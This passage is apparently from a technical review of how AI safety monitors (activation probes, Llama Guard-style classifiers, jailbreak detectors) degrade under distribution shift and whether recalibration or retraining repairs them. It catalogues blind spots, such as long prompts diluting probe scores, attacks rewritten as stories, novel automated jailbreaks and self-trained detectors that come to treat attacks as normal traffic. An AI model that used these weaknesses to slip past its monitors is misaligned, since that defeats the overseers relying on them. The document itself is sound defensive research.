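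The two simplest probes were trained the same way and differed only in how they combined token scores when deployed. Replacing the plain average with the highest value of a moving average cut misses from 99.1% to 1.7%. The individual tokens therefore still carried evidence of the attack, which the plain average had diluted. But the change also raised false positives to 13.5%, far too many for ordinary traffic.

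Training on long prompts fixed both kinds of error but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations for so many tokens did not fit in the processors' memory. The windowed probe, which keeps the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, did almost as well after training only on short prompts.

The windowed probe's higher false-positive rate doesn't explain its advantage over the ordinary attention probe. Kramár and colleagues also chose thresholds with missed attacks counting for a fifth as much, which made the probes less likely to flag prompts. At those thresholds, the windowed probe missed 10% of long attacks and flagged 0.4% of long harmless prompts. The ordinary attention probe missed 92% and flagged none.

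Fixing the length problem did little to help catch some other attacks. When Gemini rewrote short attack requests as stories, the windowed probe missed 42% of them and the ordinary attention probe missed 43%. A prompted judge can also fail on long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks while flagging 0.2% of long harmless prompts. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the long attacks. Flash Lite had no threshold to lower, so its operator would need a different prompt or a better judge.

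### Harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets

Developers often train a monitor on part of a dataset and test it on the rest. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, showed how misleading this can be. They trained each probe on one dataset of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, then tested it on held-out requests from those datasets and on three datasets not used in training: HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful requests, and Dolly, which contains harmless ones.

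| Model and harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar datasets | Dolly flagged (harmless) | HarmBench flagged (harmful) | AdvBench flagged (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.2% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

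These figures come from a fixed threshold, but they rule out a simple shift in the scores. The Gemma probe in the first row flagged 10.2% of Dolly's harmless requests and none of HarmBench's harmful ones. Any threshold low enough to catch a HarmBench request would therefore also flag more than 10% of harmless requests like Dolly's. Nine of the 14 probes that Wang and colleagues tested this way flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly.

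To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make harmful requests harmless while keeping their grammar and length, such as by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o rephrased the rewrites so that they no longer resembled the original requests, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. On the familiar datasets, a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy, so a monitor could score well on them by recognising vocabulary.

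This shortcut worked on the training data because harmful requests came from one dataset, with its own style, and harmless requests came from another, much as fractures went with particular scanners in the X-ray example. The language models' activations may still contain information about harm, and a probe trained on harmful and harmless requests with the same wording might find it.

Training on more varied data helps, but a monitor can still do worse on traffic unlike its training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, including requests for harmful content, attempts to evade safeguards and instructions hidden in documents. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 when every dataset was represented in training. Fomin then left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it. The AUC for the pooled predictions was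 0.912. Across four language models, the gap between the two tests ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

That drop in AUC means a larger drop in recall at a strict threshold. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal spread and the probe flags 1% of harmless prompts, recall is 92% at an AUC of 0.996 and 34% at an AUC of 0.912.

Fomin found that another classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy. Identifying the dataset is a useful shortcut because, after Fomin merged two similar datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 contained only harmful or only harmless prompts. Single-label datasets don't fully explain the gap between the two tests, which was still 12.5 points across five datasets with a substantial share of both kinds of prompt.

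Some of the lost AUC may come from shifted scores, as in the earlier example of English and Swahili requests, because the 0.912 figure combines predictions from many probes, each trained with a different dataset left out. The standard remedies Fomin tried, including reweighting the training examples and balancing the classes, did not close the gap.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which token's activations it reads. On HarmBench, accuracy was 43% when the probe read the last token of the user's message and 65% when it read the last token before the model began its answer. On LLMail, a set of prompt-injection attacks, accuracy was 71% at the first position and 29% at the second. These accuracies were measured at one threshold, so shifted scores may account for part of the difference. Still, an operator who finds a blind spot should test other positions before concluding that the model's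 activations contain no sign of the harm.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, changed the reading position differently, by adding a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the message. The probe read the activations at the end of this instruction, and the system then discarded the instruction so that it would not affect the model's answer. They used 13 datasets, again holding out one at a time for testing, and compared each dataset's attacks with the same pool of harmless prompts.

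| Text added after the message | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Instruction to classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Instruction to classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The table gives the average change in AUC, in points, compared with adding nothing. Asking for a classification helped the Llama and Gemma probes even when the labels had no meaning. The Qwen probe had less room to improve because it already ranked prompts very well. On Llama, the malicious-or-benign instruction raised the AUC for HarmBench from 81 to 91. However, large losses on individual datasets may not be visible in the averages. The instruction to read carefully reduced the AUC on Mosscap from 83 to 63.

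This repair was an extension in the terms used earlier, because the probe received different activations and had new weights. Even without an added instruction, the Llama probe, which had trained on many other datasets, ranked HarmBench attacks far better than chance. Its more varied training data probably explains much of the improvement over the failures that Wang and colleagues reported, although the two studies also used different layers and types of classifier.

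### Safety classifiers with unreliable probabilities

The miscalibration that Liu and colleagues found in 2024 had different causes in different classifiers. They tried three repairs without retraining. The first, temperature scaling, changes only the slope. They fitted the temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 hand-written prompts, and applied it unchanged to other datasets.

The second repair, contextual calibration, adds a constant to each log-odds score. The operator gives the classifier a blank input and chooses the constant that would make that input's score 0.50. The third, batch calibration, also adds a constant but bases it on the average prediction for a batch of unlabelled cases. The table shows the expected calibration error on 602 answers from language models, many of them under attack.

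| Classifier | No repair | Temperature | Constant from blank input | Constant from average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 30.8% | 30.1% | 21.2% | 19.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8% | 8.8% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.4% | 14.3% | 13.1% |

Adding a constant to the original Llama Guard's scores reduced its calibration error by about a third, while temperature scaling hardly changed it, which suggests that the scores were too high or too low overall. For Llama Guard 3, temperature scaling more than halved the error, which suggests that its scores were too extreme. Adding a constant calculated from its score on a blank input made its calibration worse. Llama Guard 3 gave a blank exchange a 98.8% probability of being safe, so this method added about 4.4 to the log-odds of harm for every exchange, which turns a 10% probability of harm into 90%.

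The constant based on the average prediction corrects for a low average score as if it were bias, even when the average is low because harm is rare. Nearly half of the answers in this test were harmful. On traffic with 1% harm, a well-calibrated classifier would have an average score of 1%, and the method would still add about 4.6 to every log-odds score.

Liu and colleagues also grouped the answers by the language model that wrote them. Llama Guard's average error across ten models was 31.7%, and temperature scaling reduced it only to 29.0%. These figures are noisy because each group had just 33 to 69 answers, spread over 15 confidence ranges. With so few answers in each range, even a well-calibrated classifier would show some error.

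The choice of labelled data made a larger difference in another test. Llama Guard's error on a set of user prompts was 28.6%. The temperature fitted on XSTest lowered it to 26.0%, while one fitted on 100 examples from the same source as the test prompts lowered it to 19.9%. Temperature scaling probably can't fix the remaining error. Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged only 2.4% of the harmless ones, so its scores were probably too low overall. Adding a constant could raise them, but the published error rates don't show how well the scores ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones.

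Probabilities remain unreliable on unfamiliar data even when a newer model supplies them. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) considered operators whose privacy rules prevent people from reading user traffic. They trained a second model to estimate the chance that a safety classifier's verdict was right, and tested it on each of 13 datasets after training it on the other 12. The three safety classifiers missed 46% to 59% of harmful cases on average and flagged 6% to 10% of harmless ones.

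The lowest calibration error was 0.206, for a second model that assessed GPT-OSS-Safeguard's verdicts. Assuming that every verdict was right would have given an error of 0.307. The estimates were more useful for ranking verdicts, with an AUC of 0.781 for placing correct verdicts above incorrect ones. With the best rankings, an operator could accept 37.5% to 52% of a classifier's verdicts, of which 15% would be wrong, and send the rest to a stronger classifier.

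These figures describe the second model's probabilities, not the safety classifiers' scores. They also average over datasets that may each need a different correction. If the operator could label some cases from the new traffic, fitting a constant and slope to them might remove much of the error. But the privacy rules in this setting forbid such labeling, and a correction fitted on other datasets may not work on the new traffic.

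### A simulated change to the embeddings

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* reports a much larger failure. Sahoo and colleagues trained a logistic regression to detect toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, each scaled to a length of 1. They then altered the test comments' embeddings to imitate a model update. At a drift setting of 0.028, AUC fell from at least 0.85 to 0.50, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. They concluded that operators must retrain such classifiers after every model update.

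The paper describes a drift of 0.02 as 2% of the embedding's length, or a turn of about one degree. For one of the three kinds of drift, random noise, this is wrong. The published formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 coordinates. Its total length is about

0.02 × √896 = 0.60,

which is 60% of the embedding's length and turns it by about 31 degrees. At a setting of 0.028, the noise is 84% of the embedding's length and the turn is 40 degrees.

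Even noise this large doesn't fully explain the result. In the paper's appendix, a typical classifier score has size 1, and noise at a setting of 0.028 disturbs it with a standard deviation of 0.84. That would change the sign of a typical score only about 12% of the time, far too rarely to reduce AUC to 0.50. The classifier also divides each coordinate by its spread in the training data, which could enlarge the noise in coordinates that normally vary little, so a collapse is possible. But the cause would be heavy noise rather than a 2% change.

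The second kind of drift adds the same small vector to every embedding. Here a setting of 0.02 really does mean 2% of the embedding's length. If *z* is an embedding, *v* the direction of the shift, σ its size, *w* the classifier's weights and *b* its constant, the new score is

*w*·(*z* + σ*v*) + *b* = (*w*·*z* + *b*) + σ(*w*·*v*).

The last term is the same for every comment, so the ranking doesn't change and moving the threshold corrects the fault completely. The experiment then scales each embedding back to a length of 1, but this should make little difference. Even at the largest setting, 0.15, a shift in a random direction changes the lengths by only about 1%, and by almost the same amount for every comment.

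The paper reports that all three kinds of drift reduced AUC to between 0.46 and 0.52 at the largest setting. The published formula can hardly produce that result for a fixed shift, so either the code differs from the formula or the measurement contains an error.

The third kind mixes each embedding with a randomly rotated copy of itself, and the largest setting corresponds to an angle of 13.5 degrees. Under the cosine rule described earlier, an AUC of 0.90 would fall only to about 0.89. The AUC can fall further than that with real embeddings, but a fall to chance would still need an explanation.

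The paper also reports that instruction tuning makes toxic comments harder to detect, because the two classes were about 20% less separated in the instruction-tuned model. However, the paper compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion, so the difference in size could explain some or all of the result.

The finding about confidence is more plausible, because noise can push scores across zero without bringing them closer to it on average.

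Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated drift may not resemble real updates and that the size of drift in production is an open question. The tests on real updates described earlier found smaller and more varied effects. Shire and Kim found that scores mainly shifted, Tsatsos found almost no loss of AUC on familiar prompts, and Duan found some large losses that retraining usually repaired. An operator should therefore test a probe after every update to the guarded model, but these results don't justify retraining it every time.

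## Experiments that repaired safety classifiers after a shift

An experiment can show that a monitor needed retraining only if it also measures how well the old monitor does with a new threshold. The simplest way to check this is to compare the old and retrained monitors on the shifted data at the same false-positive rate, because any extra recall must then come from better ranking. Few experiments on safety classifiers make this comparison, and some report gains that a new threshold alone might have produced.

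### Weekly retraining against a frozen detector

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a language model's safeguards. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where users shared and voted on them. The researchers sampled these day by day according to the votes, so that the mix reflected their popularity.

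The researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model on the first month of prompts and tested three versions on later months. They left the first version frozen and retrained the other two every week. The second version learned from correct labels for all past prompts, while the third learned from the detector's own labels after the first month.

| Version | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
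|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained on correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the frozen detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks and the retrained versions missed 0.3%. No single new threshold would have closed that gap, so the frozen detector had become worse at ranking jailbreaks above harmless inputs. Whether the gap justifies weekly retraining depends on what share of jailbreaks the operator needs to catch. In the last month the frozen detector still caught 94.5% at the same false-positive rate, which is enough for an operator who needs 90% but not for one who needs 99%.

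The test's reuse of jailbreak templates favours retraining. Piet and colleagues combined only 76 distinct templates from the website with thousands of different harmful requests, so a detector retrained on last week's prompts had often already seen this week's templates. Real users copy popular jailbreaks too, but retraining would help less against attackers who write their own.

Piet and colleagues also tried retraining less of the model and using a smaller model, TinyLlama. The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate.

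| Part retrained | Frozen | Correct labels | Own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole three-billion-parameter model | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Final layer only | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |
| TinyLlama | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |

Retraining only the final layer, which is much like refitting a probe, worked as well as retraining the whole model if the labels were correct. Retraining the final layer on the detector's own labels did worse than not retraining.

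### Learning from its own mistakes

If a detector labels an attack as harmless, the next version learns to let that attack through, so self-training depends on a detector that is already nearly right. When Piet and colleagues trained the first version on one week of human labels instead of a month, weekly self-training reached a recall of 97.5% at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly below the 98.0% of a frozen detector. Recall fell to 96.7% with monthly retraining and 96.3% with retraining every two months. At a stricter false-positive rate of 0.3%, weekly self-training reached 97.3%, compared with 95.5% for the frozen detector and 99.8% for training on correct labels.

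Sudden changes are more dangerous. The self-trained detector caught only 10% of successful attacks from one automated method and 14% from another, neither of which was in its data. If those attacks had appeared in live traffic, the detector would have labeled most of them harmless and added them to its training set.

Piet and colleagues suggest watching for such attacks with a separate test that needs no labels. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, a language model separates the jailbreak from the harmful request inside it. The system then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and marks the prompt as a jailbreak if the answers contain five or more kinds of harm. This test caught 51% and 79% of the successful automated attacks. It caught 95.9% of the benchmark's successful jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, fewer than the self-trained detector caught, so its findings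 are better suited to human review than to automatic training.

Self-training would also be harder if attacks were rare. The benchmark has one jailbreak for every five harmless prompts, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% adds about 20 false jailbreak labels to almost 3,900 true ones. If only 0.1% of real prompts were attacks, a million prompts would produce about 1,000 true attack labels and 1,000 false ones, so about half the prompts used as examples of attacks to train the next version would be harmless.

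### A recall gain from fine-tuning and a new threshold

Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, updated a toxicity classifier after two shifts. For the milder shift, they trained it on older reader comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on newer ones. For the other, they trained it on Jigsaw, another set of online comments, and tested it on DynaHate, a set of examples people wrote to expose the weaknesses of hate-speech classifiers.

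A measure of overall change in the text raised no alarm on either dataset, but measures more closely related to harm did. On Civil Comments, the alarms came from increases in attacks on people's identity and in toxic comments the classifier missed, both of which required human annotations to measure. On DynaHate, they came from sharp rises in the classifier's uncertainty and average score. However, the overall measure reached 0.28 on DynaHate, just under the alarm level of 0.30 that the researchers had chosen.

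After an alarm, Xin and colleagues selected 800 examples for low-rank fine-tuning. They favoured toxic comments with low scores, harmless comments with high scores, and comments with uncertain predictions. This selection required a correct label for every candidate. For DynaHate, they used 3,000 labelled comments, half for choosing examples and half for setting a new threshold.

| DynaHate | Old model, old threshold | Updated model, new threshold |
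|---|---|---|
| Recall | 71.1% | 85.2% |
| Harmless comments flagged | 63% | 71% |
| False alarms as a share of all comments | 28% | 32% |
| Macro F1 | 0.533 | 0.534 |

Recall rose by 14 points, but macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for toxic and harmless comments, hardly changed. Xin and colleagues also used different data to set the two models' thresholds. They set the old model's to catch 85% of toxic comments on Jigsaw and the updated model's to catch 85% on DynaHate. The updated model then caught 85.2%. The old model would also have caught about 85% with a threshold set on DynaHate, but they did not test this.

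Fine-tuning may have reduced the number of false alarms at that recall. If the scores of toxic and harmless comments follow two bell curves of equal spread, the old model would have needed to flag about 80% of harmless comments to catch 85% of toxic ones, compared with 71% for the updated model. On that rough estimate, fine-tuning improved the ranking, raising AUC from about 0.56 to 0.64. The updated model was still a poor classifier, since only about 60% of the DynaHate test comments it flagged were toxic, compared with about 55% of all comments in the test set.

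The smaller gain on Civil Comments is better evidence for fine-tuning. Recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8% while the share of harmless comments flagged stayed at about 21%, which a new threshold alone could not normally achieve.

Xin and colleagues also fine-tuned on 800 randomly chosen examples, half of them toxic, and concluded that careful selection worked better. However, the differences in accuracy may come from the test data, which appear to have contained different shares of toxic comments. On DynaHate, the published recall and share of missed comments imply that 43% of comments were toxic in the test of random selection and 55% in the other tests. On Civil Comments, the implied shares are 33% and 50%.

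### Two probes on a frozen classifier

Sandoval and Topcu tried a repair that uses fewer resources and leaves the safety classifier's weights unchanged. Their system, Regime-Conditional Verification (RCV), adds two linear probes to the classifier, one for cases it called safe and one for cases it called unsafe. Each probe takes the classifier's internal state, a list of 4,096 or 5,120 numbers, as input and estimates the probability that the verdict contradicts the operator's policy. If that probability exceeds 50%, the system reverses the verdict.

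A "safe" verdict can only be wrong by missing harm, and an "unsafe" verdict only by blocking something harmless, so the two kinds of mistake may leave different signs in the classifier's internal state. Sandoval and Topcu tested whether one probe with a separate calibration map for each verdict would be enough. For the Beaver classifier on a public dataset, this raised agreement with the policy from 78.7% to 88.9%, while using a separate probe for each verdict raised it to 92.0%. The maps can stretch or shift a probe's output, but they can't make the probe use different features for each verdict.

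The policy included a rule that two of the three classifiers had not learned in training. Under this rule, agreeing to help with a harmful request is a violation even if the answer contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, both classifiers' recall was initially about 12 percentage points lower for this rule than for familiar ones. RCV reduced this gap to at most 1.8 points. The third classifier had already learned the rule and did not improve.

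In another version of RCV, the probes read only the classifier's score. Reversing verdicts based on the score is essentially the same as moving the threshold, so this version came closest to testing recalibration alone. The table shows how many of the harmful cases missed by the classifier each version caught.

| Classifier and dataset | Probes reading the score | Probes reading the internal state |
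|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 22.4% | 70.3% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 5.9% | 38.3% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 69.9% | 80.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 9.9% | 34.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 3.1% | 29.1% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 44.5% | 54.6% |

Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had passed many harmful cases with high confidence, so their scores were of little use for spotting mistakes. Beaver's score was much more useful for this. But the comparison does not hold false positives equal, and a lower threshold would have caught more harmful cases and also raised more false alarms.

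One result is harder to attribute to the threshold. For Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardMix, the internal-state probes reduced the share of harmless cases blocked from 4.1% to 2.6% and raised agreement with the policy by 2.0 points. Fewer false alarms can account for only part of that rise, so recall must have improved too.

The probes learned the policy from labels generated by a language model, GPT-5-Nano, so they could also learn its mistakes. When Sandoval and Topcu compared the results with human labels, the repair helped in four of six combinations. In one of the other two, WildGuard's agreement with human labels on WildGuardMix fell from 98.7% to 95.7%, although its agreement with GPT-5-Nano rose. Part of that dataset came from WildGuard's own training data, which may explain why its initial agreement with the human labels was so high.

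### The alarm, the audit and the acceptance gate

RCV also includes a procedure for repairing the probes when traffic changes:

1. The system counts verdicts that the probes consider doubtful, and raises an alarm if they become more common than on clean traffic.
2. The operator labels 300 recent cases and refits the probes.
3. The operator tests the new probes on another 300 labelled cases. They pass this acceptance gate if recall is at most 5 points below its level before the change and the false-positive rate is at most 5 points above.
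4. If they fail, the operator adds 300 more cases to the audit and tries again, up to a total of 1,200. After that, fine-tuning the classifier is the last resort.

Refitting the probes estimates thousands of weights, so it is more than recalibration, although it costs far less than fine-tuning the classifier.

Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 episodes of drift with Llama Guard 3. They tested ten categories of harm that the probes had not seen, adding one at a time to ordinary traffic and repeating each test ten times with different random choices. In a separate test, the alarm sounded for every category, typically once the category made up 11.5% of traffic, but it also sounded on 14 of 90 clean streams.

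New probes passed the gate in 79 of the 100 episodes, 64 of them after the first audit. When the researchers let audits use every available label, new probes passed in 87 episodes.

Repairs were needed less often than these numbers suggest. Of the 79 accepted updates, 44 raised recall on the gate's test cases, 27 left it unchanged and 8 lowered it. In the latter 35, the old probes had recall at least as high as the new ones on the same cases, so they also met the recall standard. An operator who tested the old probes before refitting them could have avoided many of those updates. The median recall of the old probes was 79.2% in episodes that ended with an accepted update and 70.6% in those that did not, so the procedure succeeded more often when the old probes were still working better.

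The gate was also imprecise. In one episode, only 47 of its 300 test cases were harmful, and a new probe had to catch at least 36 of them to meet the required recall of 76.05%. A probe with a true recall of 80% would fail that test about 22% of the time, and one with a true recall of 70% would pass about 21% of the time. Retrying after a failure gives a weak repair more chances to pass by luck.

More audit labels rarely helped. In the 13 episodes that never passed, Sandoval and Topcu used between 1,817 and 3,720 labels, but the median change in recall after the first 300 was zero. A linear probe may have been too simple for these episodes, or the internal state may have lacked the necessary information. Chance also affected which episodes passed. Three that passed with the smaller budget failed when the researchers drew different cases for the larger audits.

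### Fine-tuning as the last resort

Sandoval and Topcu carried out the last step on just one of the 13 failed episodes. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 480 labelled cases and then refitted the probes.

| System | Recall | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.3% | 4.7% |
| Original classifier with refitted probes | 78.6% | 3.2% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 82.5% | 7.5% |
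| Fine-tuned classifier with refitted probes | 79.1% | 3.1% |

Fine-tuning raised the classifier's recall on its own by about 6 points but made it block more harmless cases. Once the original and fine-tuned classifiers both had refitted probes, their recall differed by half a point. On a larger test set of 2,820 cases, the original classifier passed the gate's standard both with refitted probes and alone. The earlier failure came from the small test sample, and the experiment does not show that fine-tuning was necessary.

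A series of repairs can also weaken the alarm. After each accepted update, the procedure treats the new attack as part of normal traffic. In two of five sequences of attacks, a later attack raised no alarm, and in one of these sequences attacks already made up more than half of what the system treated as normal. Without an alarm, no audit took place, so nobody could tell whether the monitor was missing the new attack.

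### A gate that demands improvement

A stricter gate keeps out useless updates but can also reject useful ones. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the possible purposes of a bank customer's message. Their gate accepted an update only if it gave a statistically significant improvement on 80 new cases and lost no more than 5 points of accuracy on earlier tasks.

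With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the gate accepted every update to a new task, with gains of 11 to 33 points, and rejected every update on a control task where nothing had changed. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it also rejected a useful update for sorting financial tweets in all three runs. The update improved accuracy on the 80 cases by 2.5 to 7.5 points, which was too little to be statistically significant in such a small sample. Methods without the gate finished at 69% to 73% accuracy on that task, compared with 66% for the gated model.

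The same experiments include shifts that no threshold could repair. On the banking and financial tasks, the smaller model was wrong in 30% to 60% of even its most confident 5% of answers. On banking messages, fine-tuning on 150 labelled cases raised accuracy from 18% to 40%, and 300 cases raised it to 47%. The gate rejected an update based on only 75 cases. Saeed and colleagues did not compare fine-tuning with recalibration on the new tasks' labels, but recalibrating the model's confidence would not have corrected most of its wrong answers.

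### Recalibration compared directly with retraining

The clearest direct comparison comes from lending. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used a dataset of 1.35 million loans. They trained a boosted-tree model on loans issued before 2010 to predict defaults, then tested different ways of maintaining it on loans from 2010 to 2018.

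| Maintenance | Average AUC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.608 | 3.5% |
| New isotonic map every year | 0.608 | 2.6% |
| Retraining every year on the previous three years | 0.661 | 2.5% |
| One retraining and two recalibrations in nine years | 0.641 | 3.2% |

Recalibration and yearly retraining ended with almost the same calibration error, but only retraining improved the ranking. In the clinical comparisons described earlier, refitting usually added little because the old weights still worked. Here, retraining once gave more than half of the gain from retraining every year. Some of that gain may come from having more training data rather than from adapting to change, because the first model was trained only on the early loans.

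Shire and Kim compared two repairs for AI probes. Resetting the threshold, as described earlier, restored the false-positive rate, but realigning the activations often did not. With the old threshold still in place, one realignment method left the false-positive rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, and another did so in 13. The old probes already ranked prompts well, so they needed a new threshold, which realignment did not provide.

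Shire and Kim note that realignment repaired all 111 outdated probes in one of Duan's tests, but that test counted a probe as repaired if it regained enough AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. The two results are compatible because realignment can recover a lost ranking without correcting the threshold, which the operator must still reset afterwards.

Shire and Kim also describe a concurrent study that comes closer to comparing a new threshold with new weights. It compared the recall of frozen and refitted probes, at a 1% false positive rate, across several training stages of two language models. Most of the difference in recall appeared after the stage in which the model learns from example answers. Realignment removed much of this difference, but sometimes did worse than the frozen probe.

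Other experiments tested recalibration but did not compare it with retraining. When Fomin tested a classifier of malicious prompts on unfamiliar datasets, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 raised the F1 score from 0.793 to 0.848. Fomin chose the threshold on the test data, so this is the best possible result for a single threshold, and an operator with few labels would probably do somewhat worse.

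Recalibration can also preserve accuracy by making a system decide fewer cases. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied a system that answers requests only when it is confident enough. When 30% of requests fell outside its scope, the precision of its answers dropped to 75.3%. Correcting for the new mix of requests restored precision to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. When the right answers changed for some inputs, recalibrating on fresh labels roughly halved the share of requests the system answered. After a larger change, the recalibrated system answered none.

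*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision-making models, still lists as an open question whether continual recalibration can maintain quality without full retraining. The experiments on safety classifiers do not settle it, because none of them compares the recall of recalibrated and retrained classifiers at equal false-positive rates, using the same new labels after the same shift.

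| Trial | Repairs tested | New labels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues | Best single threshold; weekly retraining | None for self-training; all past prompts for the version with correct labels | Recall of 95.8% against 99.7% at 0.1% false positives |
| Xin and colleagues, DynaHate | Low-rank fine-tuning with a new threshold | 3,000 | Recall up from 71% to 85%, harmless comments flagged up from 63% to 71% |
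| Sandoval and Topcu, new policy | Probes reading the score; probes reading the internal state | About 9,400 to 13,100, from a language model | 3% to 70% of missed harm recovered from the score, 29% to 81% from the internal state |
| Sandoval and Topcu, drift | Refitted probes; fine-tuning in one episode | 600 to 1,500 per episode | 79 of 100 updates accepted, 44 of them with higher recall |
| Saeed and colleagues | Low-rank fine-tuning with a strict gate | 560 per new task | Large gains accepted, some moderate gains rejected |
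| Shire and Kim | New threshold; realignment | None | New threshold restored the false-positive rate, realignment often did not |
| Rahman and Tabassum | Yearly recalibration; yearly retraining | Outcomes of past loans | Similar calibration, but AUC of 0.608 against 0.661 |

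## Faults that recalibration hides or makes worse

A monitor can be perfectly calibrated and still catch nothing. Suppose an update to the guarded model leaves a probe's scores unrelated to harm, with an AUC of 0.5, and 1% of traffic is harmful. The operator fits a new intercept and slope to a large audit. The fitted slope is 0, because a higher score no longer means a higher chance of harm, and the fitted intercept is log(1/99), or −4.60. Every case now scores 0.01. The calibration error is zero because 1% of cases are harmful, but the monitor flags nothing at a threshold of 0.10.

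A flag rate of zero is easy to notice, but partial damage can look like an improvement. The table shows how a perfectly recalibrated monitor would perform at a threshold of 0.10 and a base rate of 1%, if the scores of harmful and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal spread.

| AUC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.9% |
| 0.87 | 24% | 1.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
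| 0.50 | 0% | 0% |

At an AUC of 0.70, the recalibrated monitor misses 998 of every 1,000 harmful cases, even though its probabilities are exactly calibrated and users get about one-fiftieth as many false refusals as they did at 0.99. Without recalibration, its overconfident scores would have kept crossing the threshold, and complaints about false refusals might have led someone to the fault.

### Recalibrating before the cause is known

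Even when a monitor still ranks cases well, a correction that fits today's data may be the wrong one to deploy. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, criticise researchers who adjust a clinical model as soon as they find it miscalibrated, without asking why. In their main example, researchers at Hospital A build a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds that the predictions are wrong for its own patients and recalibrates the model. The cause is a difference in how pathologists at the two hospitals assess tumours, and the right response depends on which of five situations applies:

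| Situation | Model to use |
|---|---|
| Hospital A's method is typical and B's is unusual | The original, in most places |
| Hospital B's method is typical and A's is unusual | The recalibrated one, in most places |
| Both methods are common | Whichever matches the local method |
| Three methods are common | One of three versions, matched to the local method |
| Hospital B is about to adopt A's method | The original, even at Hospital B |

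Swaminathan and colleagues expect automatic recalibration to do outright harm in the first and last situations. In the first, the recalibrated model still suits Hospital B and does harm only if other hospitals adopt it. The danger is more immediate in the last, because the model becomes wrong at Hospital B on the day the pathologists change their method.

Knowing the cause of a fault can also help hospitals that have no data of their own. One prostate cancer risk model came from a research trial that recorded every patient's family history. Ordinary clinics tend to note a relative's cancer only if it was serious, so a family history in their records is stronger evidence of risk than one in the trial. Any clinic can use that knowledge, whereas a constant fitted at one clinic would change the predictions for every patient, including those with no family history. Swaminathan and colleagues add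 that fitting a correction at every site is often impractical. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of those units have fewer than five beds.

Finding the cause of miscalibration is hard, and in some examples it remains uncertain. Three things may explain why the prostate model underestimated risk: the recording of family history, a change from six tissue samples per biopsy to twelve, and a change in how pathologists grade tumours. Nobody has shown how much each contributed. Two dementia models still underestimated risk for low-risk patients and overestimated it for high-risk patients after researchers had fitted a new intercept. The original patients were younger, which may explain the fault, but estimating the calibration slope would have revealed it even if the cause were unknown.

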